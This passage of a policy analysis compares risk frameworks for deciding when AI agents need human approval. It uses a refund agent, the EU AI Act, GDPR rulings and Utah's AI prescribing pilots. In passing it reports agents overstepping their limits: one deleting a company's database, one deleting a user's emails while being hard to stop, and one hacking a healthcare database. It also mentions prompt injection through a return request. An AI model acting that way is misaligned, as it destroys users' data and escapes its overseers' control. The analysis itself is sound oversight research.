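In a second example, a more cautious company uses an agent called Vibe Coder, which builds web apps for people who can't program. The company sets a minimum of 3 for both impact and likelihood, which leaves 25 of 48 risks that need specific controls. One is the deletion of files or database tables, which scores 4 for likelihood but only 3 for impact because the agent works in a test environment. If the company raised its minimum impact to 4, the deletion risk would need no specific control.

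Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically. Their examples show how to select controls, but there is no evidence yet that those controls prevent the expected harm.

### Should companies set their own thresholds?

The main objection to both frameworks is that companies choose their own thresholds, so two companies may treat the same action very differently. In the case studies, for example, Dayos bars its IT agent from production deployments, while Tencent lets CodeBuddy deploy code but requires stricter approval for projects with access to production systems.

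One argument against setting a single limit for every industry is that tolerance for error differs by domain. Khoo and colleagues note that an invented fact might be tolerable in marketing copy but not in a legal document. A single limit would be too strict for some industries and too loose for others. A $500 payment may be routine for an agent that buys advertising for a company but serious for one that manages a pensioner's savings.

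This is a good argument against one universal figure, but it does not explain why two companies doing the same job should set different limits. If two banks use similar agents to make payments for similar customers, and one requires approval above $100 and the other above $10,000, the domain can't explain the difference. The second bank may have better safeguards, or it may accept more risk. Its customers could bear some of the losses without having had a say in the limit.

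The government has so far avoided setting thresholds. When the MP Alex Yeo asked which thresholds would lead to regulation of high-risk AI, MDDI (2026) replied on July 7 that the answer depended on how an organisation uses the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It pointed to existing laws and to guidelines for finance and healthcare. Tan (2026) reports that in October, after an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian healthcare database, a minister said existing rules applied to agents and the government was reviewing how to strengthen them.

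Rules for each sector could narrow the differences without imposing one limit on everyone, and finance has gone furthest in developing them. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a white paper by MAS and industry that proposes automated checkpoints to verify each action against predefined mandates and risk limits before the agent carries it out. Someone still has to choose those limits, but the checks are automated because agents can act too fast for people to oversee.

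MAS also issued AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions on October 7, and they take effect a year later. They too let firms tailor their approach to their own risks, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports. A stronger version could let each firm set its own threshold amounts but require all firms to justify them in the same way, using expected losses and measured detection rates. MAS could consider this in 2027, when it plans to consult the industry on further guidance for agents, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*.

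## One refund agent under four frameworks

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent pay refunds and has to decide which ones a person should approve first. The four frameworks lead to different answers. The shop is choosing between two settings. In setting A, the agent can refund up to $50 to the card the customer paid with. In setting B, it can refund up to $5,000 to new bank details the customer supplies. The scores that follow are illustrative, not measurements of a real agent.

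B is riskier because one mistake can cost 100 times as much and because a fraudster who has taken over a customer's account can redirect the money. In A, the money can only go back to the card it came from.

### AURA: the weights decide

Suppose the shop scores both settings on five dimensions, where a higher score means more risk:

| Dimension | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | 0.3 | 0.9 |
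| Financial loss | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Privacy | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Consent | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Security | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Gamma, equal weights** | **20** | **58** |
| **Gamma, first two weights doubled** | **20** | **64** |

With equal weights, B's scores add up to 2.9, and 100 × 2.9 / 5 = 58. Under Satta Chiris and Mishra's sample bands, the refund gets a safeguard, such as a one-time code, but scores just below the threshold for human review.

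The shop might reasonably count reversibility and financial loss double, since the agent handles money. B's gamma is then 100 × (2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.7) / 7 = 64, so a person must review the refund. A's gamma stays at 20 because its two doubled scores average 0.2, as do all five.

B's gamma passes 60 once the first two weights are more than 25% above the others. If the shop doubled the weights on privacy and consent instead, it would fall to 50. The choice of weights therefore determines whether anyone reviews a $5,000 refund to an unfamiliar account. No set of weights can lift A's gamma above 30, because its highest score is 0.3.

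### TrustX ARC and AIVSS: the same result for both settings

Both settings are high-risk under the TrustX ARC rubric because the agent has full authority to execute transactions in each. None of the twelve dimensions depends on the amount of money. Even on blast radius, a wrong refund to one customer scores 1 whether it costs $50 or $5,000.

An assessor could instead depart from the rubric's wording and use the action-authority score from the sample profile by Liu and colleagues. The assessor could then rate A medium, but B would still be high because its refunds are hard to reverse.

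AIVSS scores security flaws, so suppose an attacker can hide instructions to the agent in a return request. Suppose also that the flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0 and the scores for the agent's ten features add up to 6. With the default multipliers, the uplift is (10 − 5) × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.9, so both settings score 7.9, which is High.

The result assumes that the flaw has the same CVSS score in both settings. An assessor might score B higher, reasoning that changing where money goes is a more serious breach of the shop's data. But CVSS has no input for the amount lost. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues note in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) that FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns against using it to measure risk and lists monetary loss among the factors to consider separately.

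### Singapore's framework: the limit decides

Under Singapore's framework, the shop can set an amount above which the agent needs approval. If that limit is between $50 and $5,000, say $200, the agent pays every refund in A on its own, but a person must approve any refund above $200 in B.

A limit based only on the amount would miss some fraud. In B, the agent could still send $150 to a stranger's account without asking. The shop could treat new bank details as one of IMDA's high-stakes checkpoints and require approval whatever the amount.

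The shop would also need to coordinate the limit across its agents. IMDA describes a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent, which protects revenue, blocks refunds above a threshold. The shop would then promise customers refunds that it does not pay.

| Framework | A: up to $50, original card | B: up to $5,000, new bank details | What the result depends on |
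|---|---|---|---|
| AURA, equal weights | 20, automatic approval | 58, safeguard without a reviewer | Scores and weights |
| AURA, first two weights doubled | 20, automatic approval | 64, human review | Scores and weights |
| TrustX ARC | High | High | Authority to execute transactions |
| AIVSS | 7.9 (High) | 7.9 (High) | The assumed flaw and the agent's features |
| Singapore, with a $200 limit | No approval | Approval above $200 | The shop's limit |

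Only AURA and Singapore's framework separate the two settings, and under both, whether a person reviews B depends on numbers the shop chose. TrustX ARC and AIVSS serve other purposes. A shop that used either to decide which refunds to review would treat a $20 refund to a known card the same way as a $5,000 transfer to a new account.

### Four ways to tune a framework

Organisations often say that they will tune a framework to their own use. This can mean changing the weights, adding dimensions, moving the cut-offs or narrowing the agent's permissions. Here is how each could affect B, starting from equal weights:

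| Change | Example | B's gamma | Human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58 | No |
| Weights | Double privacy and consent | 50 | No |
| New dimension | Effect on other systems, scored 0.1 | 50 | No |
| New dimension | Fraud, scored 0.9 | 63 | Yes |
| Cut-off | Lower it from 60 to 55 | 58 | Yes |
| Permissions | Allow refunds only to the original card | 40 | No |

The last row assumes that the restriction lowers reversibility from 0.9 to 0.4 and security from 0.7 to 0.3.

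**Permissions** are the easiest to check, because narrowing them changes what the agent can do, not just its score. A tester can request a refund to a new account and see whether the payment system blocks it. Narrowing permissions is one of the most effective safeguards available, but it has little or no effect on the agent's rating in two of the frameworks. TrustX ARC would keep the agent in the high tier even if the shop cut the maximum refund from $5,000 to $50, because the agent would still execute transactions. In AIVSS, replacing broad tools with tightly limited ones lowers the factor sum by 0.5, which would reduce the score from 7.9 to 7.7.

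The shop can check a cut-off against past refunds. Suppose it scores 1,000 past refunds to new bank details, 20 of which turned out to be fraudulent. If 15 of those 20 scored between 50 and 60, a cut-off of 60 would let most of the fraud through, and the shop would have good reason to lower it. The records are incomplete, though, because the shop may never learn whether a refund it refused was fraudulent. The shop also has to decide how much fraud to tolerate to avoid reviews, since past cases can't determine that.

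**Weights** are harder to check because they can mean two things. A weight may reflect how well a dimension predicts losses. A statistical model could estimate this from past refunds, although 20 frauds are too few to estimate five weights reliably. Or a weight may express how much the shop cares about a customer's privacy compared with its own money, which no model can estimate from past refunds.

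**New dimensions** raise a similar problem, because adding one may only change the weights of the existing dimensions. A fraud dimension, for example, largely repeats security and financial loss, so including it makes both count more. The shop can test whether a new dimension improves its predictions on refunds it did not use to choose that dimension.

An assessor who wants a particular answer can therefore reach it most easily by choosing the weights and dimensions. A manager who wants B to run unattended can argue that equal weights are neutral, while a colleague who wants a reviewer can argue that money matters most in a refund. Both arguments sound reasonable, and without outcome data neither person can show that the other is wrong. Someone can also abuse cut-offs this way by moving them after seeing a score of 58.

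One protection is to fix the weights and cut-offs before anyone scores the agent, and to record every later change with a reason. Satta Chiris and Mishra plan a similar record for AURA itself, a versioned register of dimensions and mitigations that documents what changed in each release and with what effect. AURA also lets teams change its settings while an agent is running, as their workload or risk appetite shifts, so a shop would need to log those changes too.

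### Do assessors agree with each other?

Even with fixed weights, an assessor can adjust the scores to get the rating they want. In the study by Wunder and colleagues, one participant thought a weakness deserved a Low rating and admitted "arbitrarily selecting" a physical attack, the hardest kind to carry out, to get it.

The study tested how consistently people apply CVSS, which has far more detailed guidance than any of the agent frameworks. The researchers recruited 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each used version 3.1 to rate four flaws from written descriptions.

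Participants disagreed most about scope, an input that records whether an attack can affect resources beyond the vulnerable component. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to tossing ten coins. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined scope, about 60% chose one answer and 40% the other, and the coefficient of agreement, which is 1 when everyone agrees, was below 0.1.

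Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity. Overall, the severity changed in 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%). An organisation that relies on a single assessor can therefore get different answers to the same question at different times.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. This suggests that having worked examples at hand would help a shop's assessors more than seniority.

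The researchers deliberately chose inputs and flaws that experts had described as troublesome, so the figures probably overstate how much assessors disagree about CVSS as a whole. AIVSS also requires CVSS version 4.0, which may have reduced the disagreement by replacing scope with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and the systems beyond it. Some ambiguity remained after version 4.0 was released, and the group that maintains CVSS held several meetings to clarify when an attack counts as needing a user's participation, according to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026).

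Their study shows that the disagreement extends to published scores. They compared ratings in the US National Vulnerability Database with those from the organisations that publish the flaws, such as software vendors and security researchers. Of 43,997 flaws that both sides had rated under version 3.1, 26,931 (61%) had conflicting scores. Where the scores differed, vendors tended to score about 1.2 points higher than the database and researchers about 1.1 points lower, enough to move many flaws into another severity band.

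Even a single organisation can rate similar flaws inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues grouped Microsoft's flaws that had the same description, type of weakness and affected product. In 75 of the 159 groups, Microsoft had given the flaws different ratings.

Some disagreement is legitimate. A company that ships software with an extra protection on by default can correctly rate a flaw as less severe than the original developer does. Analysts at the national database may also assume the worst when a description leaves out important details. Ratings have become more consistent since 2025, as descriptions have improved.

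These results concern software flaws, and the error rates may not carry over to agents, but they are a reason to be wary of scores close to a boundary. If a second assessor gave B 0.9 for security instead of 0.7, its gamma would rise from 58 to 62 and the refund would go to a reviewer. The same disagreement about A would raise its gamma only from 20 to 24, which would not change the outcome. A shop could have two people score each setting separately and send an action to a reviewer whenever their scores fall on different sides of the cut-off.

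Because assessors disagree, a shop should fit its weights to the refunds that went wrong. Fitting them to its assessors' past scores would reproduce the assessors' habits. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to predict one organisation's CVSS ratings could be up to 40% less accurate on another's, and they warn that such models may learn an organisation's appetite for risk instead of the severity of flaws.

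## European law: human oversight required by use

Under the European Union's AI Act, the duty to provide human oversight depends on what an AI system is used for, so an assessor can't remove it by changing a weight in a risk score. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, separately restricts when a machine alone can make important decisions about people.

### High-risk uses

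Under *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as some medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the specific uses that Annex III lists within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

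Customer refunds are not on the list, so the shop's refund agent is not high-risk in either setting, even though it can send $5,000 to a stranger in setting B. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database is generally not high-risk either. But a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it ranks three people for a summer job. The Act's purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company's loss of its own money mostly falls outside that purpose.

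According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human approver does not change a system's classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. The Act requires human oversight of systems classified as high-risk, and adding oversight does not avoid that classification, as it could in the bank formula from *Recursive Governance*.

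The provider, usually the company that develops the system, can claim an exemption for a listed use if the system does only one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already completed
- detects departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment.

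The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, for instance by predicting their reliability or performance at work.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, whether software can be exempt from the high-risk rules depends on whether it influences the decision. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" cannot. Splitting the work among several agents does not secure an exemption. If one agent extracts facts from CVs, a second scores the applicants and a third drafts the rejections, the guidelines assess all three as one system, even though the first might be exempt on its own.

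### An agent whose use can change

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions cover them, and describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary. This leaves a difficulty with general-purpose agents, because one agent can move between listed and unlisted uses within an hour:

| Task | Listed as high-risk? |
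|---|---|
| Summarise a meeting | No |
| Assess a company's creditworthiness from its accounts | No |
| Assess a consumer's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Sort school applications by the grade applied for | Yes, but an exemption may apply |
| Rank job applicants | Yes |

An agent's legal classification depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, and doesn't change with each task. If those materials present an agent as suitable for almost any task and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the whole system as high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent screening CVs. The provider would therefore have to exclude high-risk uses clearly or meet the high-risk requirements, even if most customers only want meeting notes.

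A customer can also make a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose, and under Article 25 of the Act it then takes on the provider's obligations. Changing the purpose of ordinary software usually takes a project that a legal department can notice, but a manager may be able to change an agent's purpose just by asking it to rank 40 applicants. The draft does not settle whether a single request like this counts as a modification, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until those are published, a company could reduce the risk by denying its general-purpose agent access to applicants' files.

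The draft guidelines are not binding. The newsletter article *Draft high-risk guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

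- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Oversight must match an agent's autonomy, though this does not create a general duty to approve each action. A provider would therefore struggle to defend a stop button as the only safeguard for an agent that can act as fast as the one at PocketOS. Stopping an agent can also be difficult. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note on agents by the French data protection authority (CNIL) and France's AI and Digital Council (CIANum), describes an employee of a large technology company whose agent deleted many of her work emails and who had trouble interrupting it remotely.

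Stopping an agent in a safe state also takes some design. If an official stops an AI benefits agent after 300 of 500 payments, the agent could pay those 300 people twice when it restarts, unless the system recorded where it stopped.

The provision on automation bias only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and sets no minimum detection rate. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a more accurate system is harder to supervise, because people who trust automation more are less likely to notice its failures. Overseers who know about automation bias may still find it hard to stay alert for one error in a thousand cases.

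Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person independently misses 10% of false matches, both miss only 1%. But if 8% of false matches are lookalikes that would fool anyone, both miss about 8%. National or EU law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

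### The deployer's duties and the new dates

*Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who needs a manager's permission to reject an output arguably lacks authority, and one with ten seconds for each case arguably lacks support.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people.

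These duties do not apply yet. For Annex III systems, they were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that will supervise the rules.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, on automated decisions | Already applies |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | December 2, 2027 |
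| High-risk duties for regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor that releases a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep it exempt as long as the design stays much the same. Vendors often replace an agent's underlying model, so how long the exemption lasts will largely depend on whether that counts as a significant change.

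### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), an article by the law firm Bristows, explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

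An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Human review can then come after the decision and only on request, which takes far less staff time than approving every decision in advance.

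The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what data the agency held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

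The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, the Court relied on the fact that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also wanted to close a gap in which SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender would be unable to.

CNIL and CIANum read the judgment as requiring human intervention that is real and effective and influences the final decision, which rules out purely formal approval. This goes a little further than the ruling, which concerned the status of the score and set no standard for a reviewer's work. But the inference is reasonable, because if a lender's separate decision did not stop the score from being decisive, a reviewer who clicks "approve" without looking at the case should not either.

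With agents, the decisive step may therefore come well before the one a person sees. If one agent scores a loan application and another drafts the refusal letter, a person who checks only the letter has no real influence on the outcome.

A company whose reviewers accept 99% of an agent's refusals may find it hard to show that the reviewers influence the decisions, because a low override rate could mean either that the agent is usually right or that the reviewers agree without checking. Notes on what the reviewer examined and why they agreed would be better evidence.

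Article 22 can also apply to cases that a risk score would not flag. The frameworks in the previous section concerned refunds that the shop's agent pays, since those could lose money, but a customer is more likely to need protection when the agent refuses a refund. Refusing a $5,000 refund might well count as a significant effect, while refusing $20 probably would not. A shop that reviewed only large payments could therefore leave its most legally sensitive decisions to the agent.

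### What data protection authorities add

CNIL and CIANum's note proposes ranking an agent's possible actions on each connected service by risk. The ranking would depend on whether the agent reads, changes or deletes data, whether it sends data elsewhere, and whether the data are financial or medical. A person would approve the riskier actions beforehand, much as at Singapore's voluntary checkpoints, and users could choose some of the actions that need approval.

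The note also recommends keeping a record of each task that shows which data the agent used, which other agents and services took part, and in what order. This record would help someone contest a decision and help a court see whether the reviewer or an earlier agent determined the outcome. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the note as exploratory rather than prescriptive, and lists Spain's AEPD among the other regulators that have commented on agents.

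The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, published early views on AI agents in January 2026. According to the summary in Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), the ICO says that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, and that agents may increase the number of automated decisions that trigger legal duties. The ICO also warns against defining an agent's purposes so broadly that they cover any open-ended task. These views are not formal guidance, but the ICO is developing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

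### Why require a person whatever the score?

Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 1% of loan applications and human loan officers wrongly refuse 3%. Adding a human reviewer may then increase mistakes, so the case for requiring one rests on accountability and respect rather than accuracy.

Someone should be answerable for a decision that changes a person's life, and an AI agent can't lose its job or explain itself to a tribunal. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) identifies accountability as one of three links between human oversight and fairness, along with reducing bias and reducing error. But accountability doesn't require a human to review every case, because the law can hold the company responsible or require it to name a manager who answers for the agent's decisions.

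People also need reasons they can contest. The woman in the SCHUFA case could not easily challenge her score because the agency withheld the weights used to calculate it and the lender did not know them. A human reviewer who saw only the score would not have solved this. An appeal to someone who can see the reasons and has the authority to change the result would do more.

Respect for the person affected is the strongest reason for involving a human before the decision. On this view, someone who may lose a home or a job is owed the attention of a person who can understand their circumstances, even if a machine would be right more often. An appeal offers that attention only after the harm has begun, and only to people who know how to ask. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each case doesn't offer it at all. The argument therefore supports careful review of a limited set of serious decisions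 more than a signature on every decision.

### Can people do what the rules assume?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that they share two flaws. First, evidence suggests that people often cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the promise of human oversight can make a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency adopts it without fixing the underlying problem.

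Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that a human operator can protect a technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure, even if the operator had little control. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The operators and pilots received much of the blame for these accidents, although automation and design had contributed.

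An agent's approval log could easily make the reviewer seem solely to blame. If a reviewer has to clear 200 requests a day and approves one that turns out to be disastrous, the log records who clicked "approve" but may not record that the company allowed only a few seconds for each request. Article 26 offers some protection, because it makes the company responsible for giving overseers authority, training and support. A log that also recorded the reviewer's workload and the information on the screen would make it harder to blame the reviewer alone.

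Green proposes moving from individual to institutional oversight. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It would then have to make this justification available for public review and get democratic approval before adopting the algorithm.

One reply is that unreliable overseers are a reason to design oversight better. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts that people often fail as overseers, but points out that democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions. He proposes principles such as collective decisions and limited terms for overseers. His approach is compatible with much of Green's remedy, since both rely on institutions to check the individual. Collective decisions would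 help most where reviewers make different mistakes, and much less where they all trust the same misleading output.

The first flaw Green identifies concerns error, whereas accountability and respect don't depend entirely on reviewers catching mistakes. But this doesn't justify a merely formal review, because a reviewer who can't understand a decision can't give reasons for it or fairly be held answerable for it.

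Green wrote about governments, and the requirement for democratic approval is hard to apply to a private company's refund agent. The demand for evidence is easier to apply. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a detection rate measured with test requests would be much better evidence of it than the presence of an approval button.

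## Utah's prescribing pilots: review that loosens with experience

In Utah's pilots, human review of an AI system that prescribes medicine can loosen if the system builds a good record. Doctors first approve every prescription, then review prescriptions after they are issued, and eventually check only a sample. Oversight in the pilots therefore depends on a system's performance as well as its use, whereas the EU's AI Act bases it on use.

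State and federal laws don't normally allow AI to handle prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived those restrictions, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah grants each waiver through a contract with one company, initially for up to 12 months.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

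In October 2026, Nolla Health announced permission for an AI that diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a starting price of $4.99 a month and three stages of review:

| Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription in advance |
| Up to the 500th | Review every decision afterwards |
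| After the 500th | Check a weekly sample |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the programme, gives a somewhat different account in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. Nolla can apply to move on only after "hundreds of cases" in which the AI agreed with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never missed a hard stop, a fixed rule that blocks treatment or sends the patient to a doctor. In the last stage, doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

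The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from the day the service opens. It bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service and requires written approval for any change to Nolla's safety plan.

The drug list limits harm before any doctor reviews a case. Nolla's AI can prescribe only mild treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. A badly chosen cream will usually do no worse than irritate the skin, and the patient can stop using it. The AI cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Singapore's framework also puts limits on an agent first, followed by human approvals.

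Nolla also excludes patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. These exclusions are less reliable than the drug list because they depend on accurate information about the patient. Software can always block a drug that isn't on the list, but a patient may not yet know that she is pregnant.

### Doctronic's renewals

Utah's first prescribing pilot, run by the start-up Doctronic, covers only renewals. The state published the contract, signed in October 2025, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Patients prove their identity, photograph their prescription label or pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

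It cannot renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) also lists painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs as excluded, but the contract allows milder painkillers such as ibuprofen.

The list of about 190 drugs is much riskier than Nolla's. It includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots. A mistaken renewal of either drug could contribute to a serious bleed, while a patient wrongly refused one could be left at risk of a stroke. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

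The AI must pass a case to a doctor if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. The contract sets no numerical threshold for "too complex". Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review.

Under the original contract, doctors would approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, review the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5–10% each month. The state later changed the first step to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications. The contract lists measures such as agreement with doctors but sets no pass marks, whereas Nolla has a pass mark of 95%.

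The published results are limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had graded each disagreement between the AI and its doctors, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

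From January to September 2026, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to state data described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, such as heart drugs and eye drugs. If the state counts these as its groups, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 prescriptions to get all of them through the first stage. With fewer than 600 completed, at most two groups could have finished it by the end of September.

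### What an error-free record shows

If an AI makes errors at a rate p, and each case is independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 3% and 100 cases, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean record of 100 cases therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Cases without an error | Where this falls in the pilots | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean record if 1 case in 1,000 is an error |
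|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla's prior approval ends | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | Doctronic's prior approval ends for one group | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | Nolla's review of every case ends | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic's review of every case ends | 0.24% | 29% |

The last column shows how easily these samples miss rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, Nolla has a 61% chance of reaching its 500th patient without a dangerous prescription.

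Whether an upper bound on the error rate is low enough depends on the harm an error could cause. If Nolla treated 20,000 patients, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 120 wrong prescriptions. That may be tolerable for skin creams but not for blood thinners. Utah says it requires more evidence when the risk is higher, and Doctronic faces a longer period of full review than Nolla. But within Doctronic's pilot, the same 250-prescription requirement applies to vitamins and blood thinners.

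At 95% agreement, Nolla can have five disagreements in 100 cases, and the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 10%. Many disagreements may be harmless, such as which of two creams to try first. Grading each disagreement by risk, as Doctronic does, gives the state more information than the agreement rate alone.

### Errors that reviewers miss

These bounds cover only the errors that reviewers recognise. If doctors detect 70% of errors, a clean record of 500 cases puts the upper bound at 0.6% / 0.7, or about 0.9%. Nolla's second doctor helps when the two doctors miss different errors, but neither can spot an allergy that the patient forgot to mention. Doctors may also agree too readily with a recommendation they have already seen. The state could test this by having some doctors decide before they see the AI's answer.

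Delayed harm is even harder to detect. A doctor who reviews a prescription soon after the AI issues it can't see a reaction that develops three weeks later. Doctronic has to report any adverse outcome it becomes aware of, but a patient who goes to an emergency room may never tell the company. A better check would be to compare the later hospital visits of Doctronic's patients with those of similar patients who renewed through a doctor.

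Sampling finds even fewer individual errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, five of them harmful, and doctors check a random 10%. They will miss all five in 59% of months, and any they find will already have reached the patient. Sampling can help estimate the error rate, but it protects few of the affected patients.

### New models and different patients

An error-free record is good evidence about future cases only if those cases resemble the past ones. Under Doctronic's original rule, the first 250 patients might have included 240 taking blood pressure drugs and ten taking blood thinners. Ten error-free blood thinner cases are consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. Counting each drug class separately largely fixes this, but aspirin is in the same class as apixaban, so most of the 250 cases in that class could involve aspirin.

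A new model weakens the evidence in the same way. If Nolla switched to a similar model after 500 clean cases, the old record would still provide some evidence about the new model. But only new cases would test it directly, and after 50 clean ones the upper bound would be 5.8%. Doctronic's contract provides for regular updates to the AI's clinical guidelines and for using patients' outcomes in its training, but does not restart the count after a change.

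Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. This is even weaker evidence because renewing a long-term prescription requires different judgements, such as whether the patient still needs the drug.

### Objections and replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately because they were concerned that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the AI had to demonstrate consistent safety before review could loosen.

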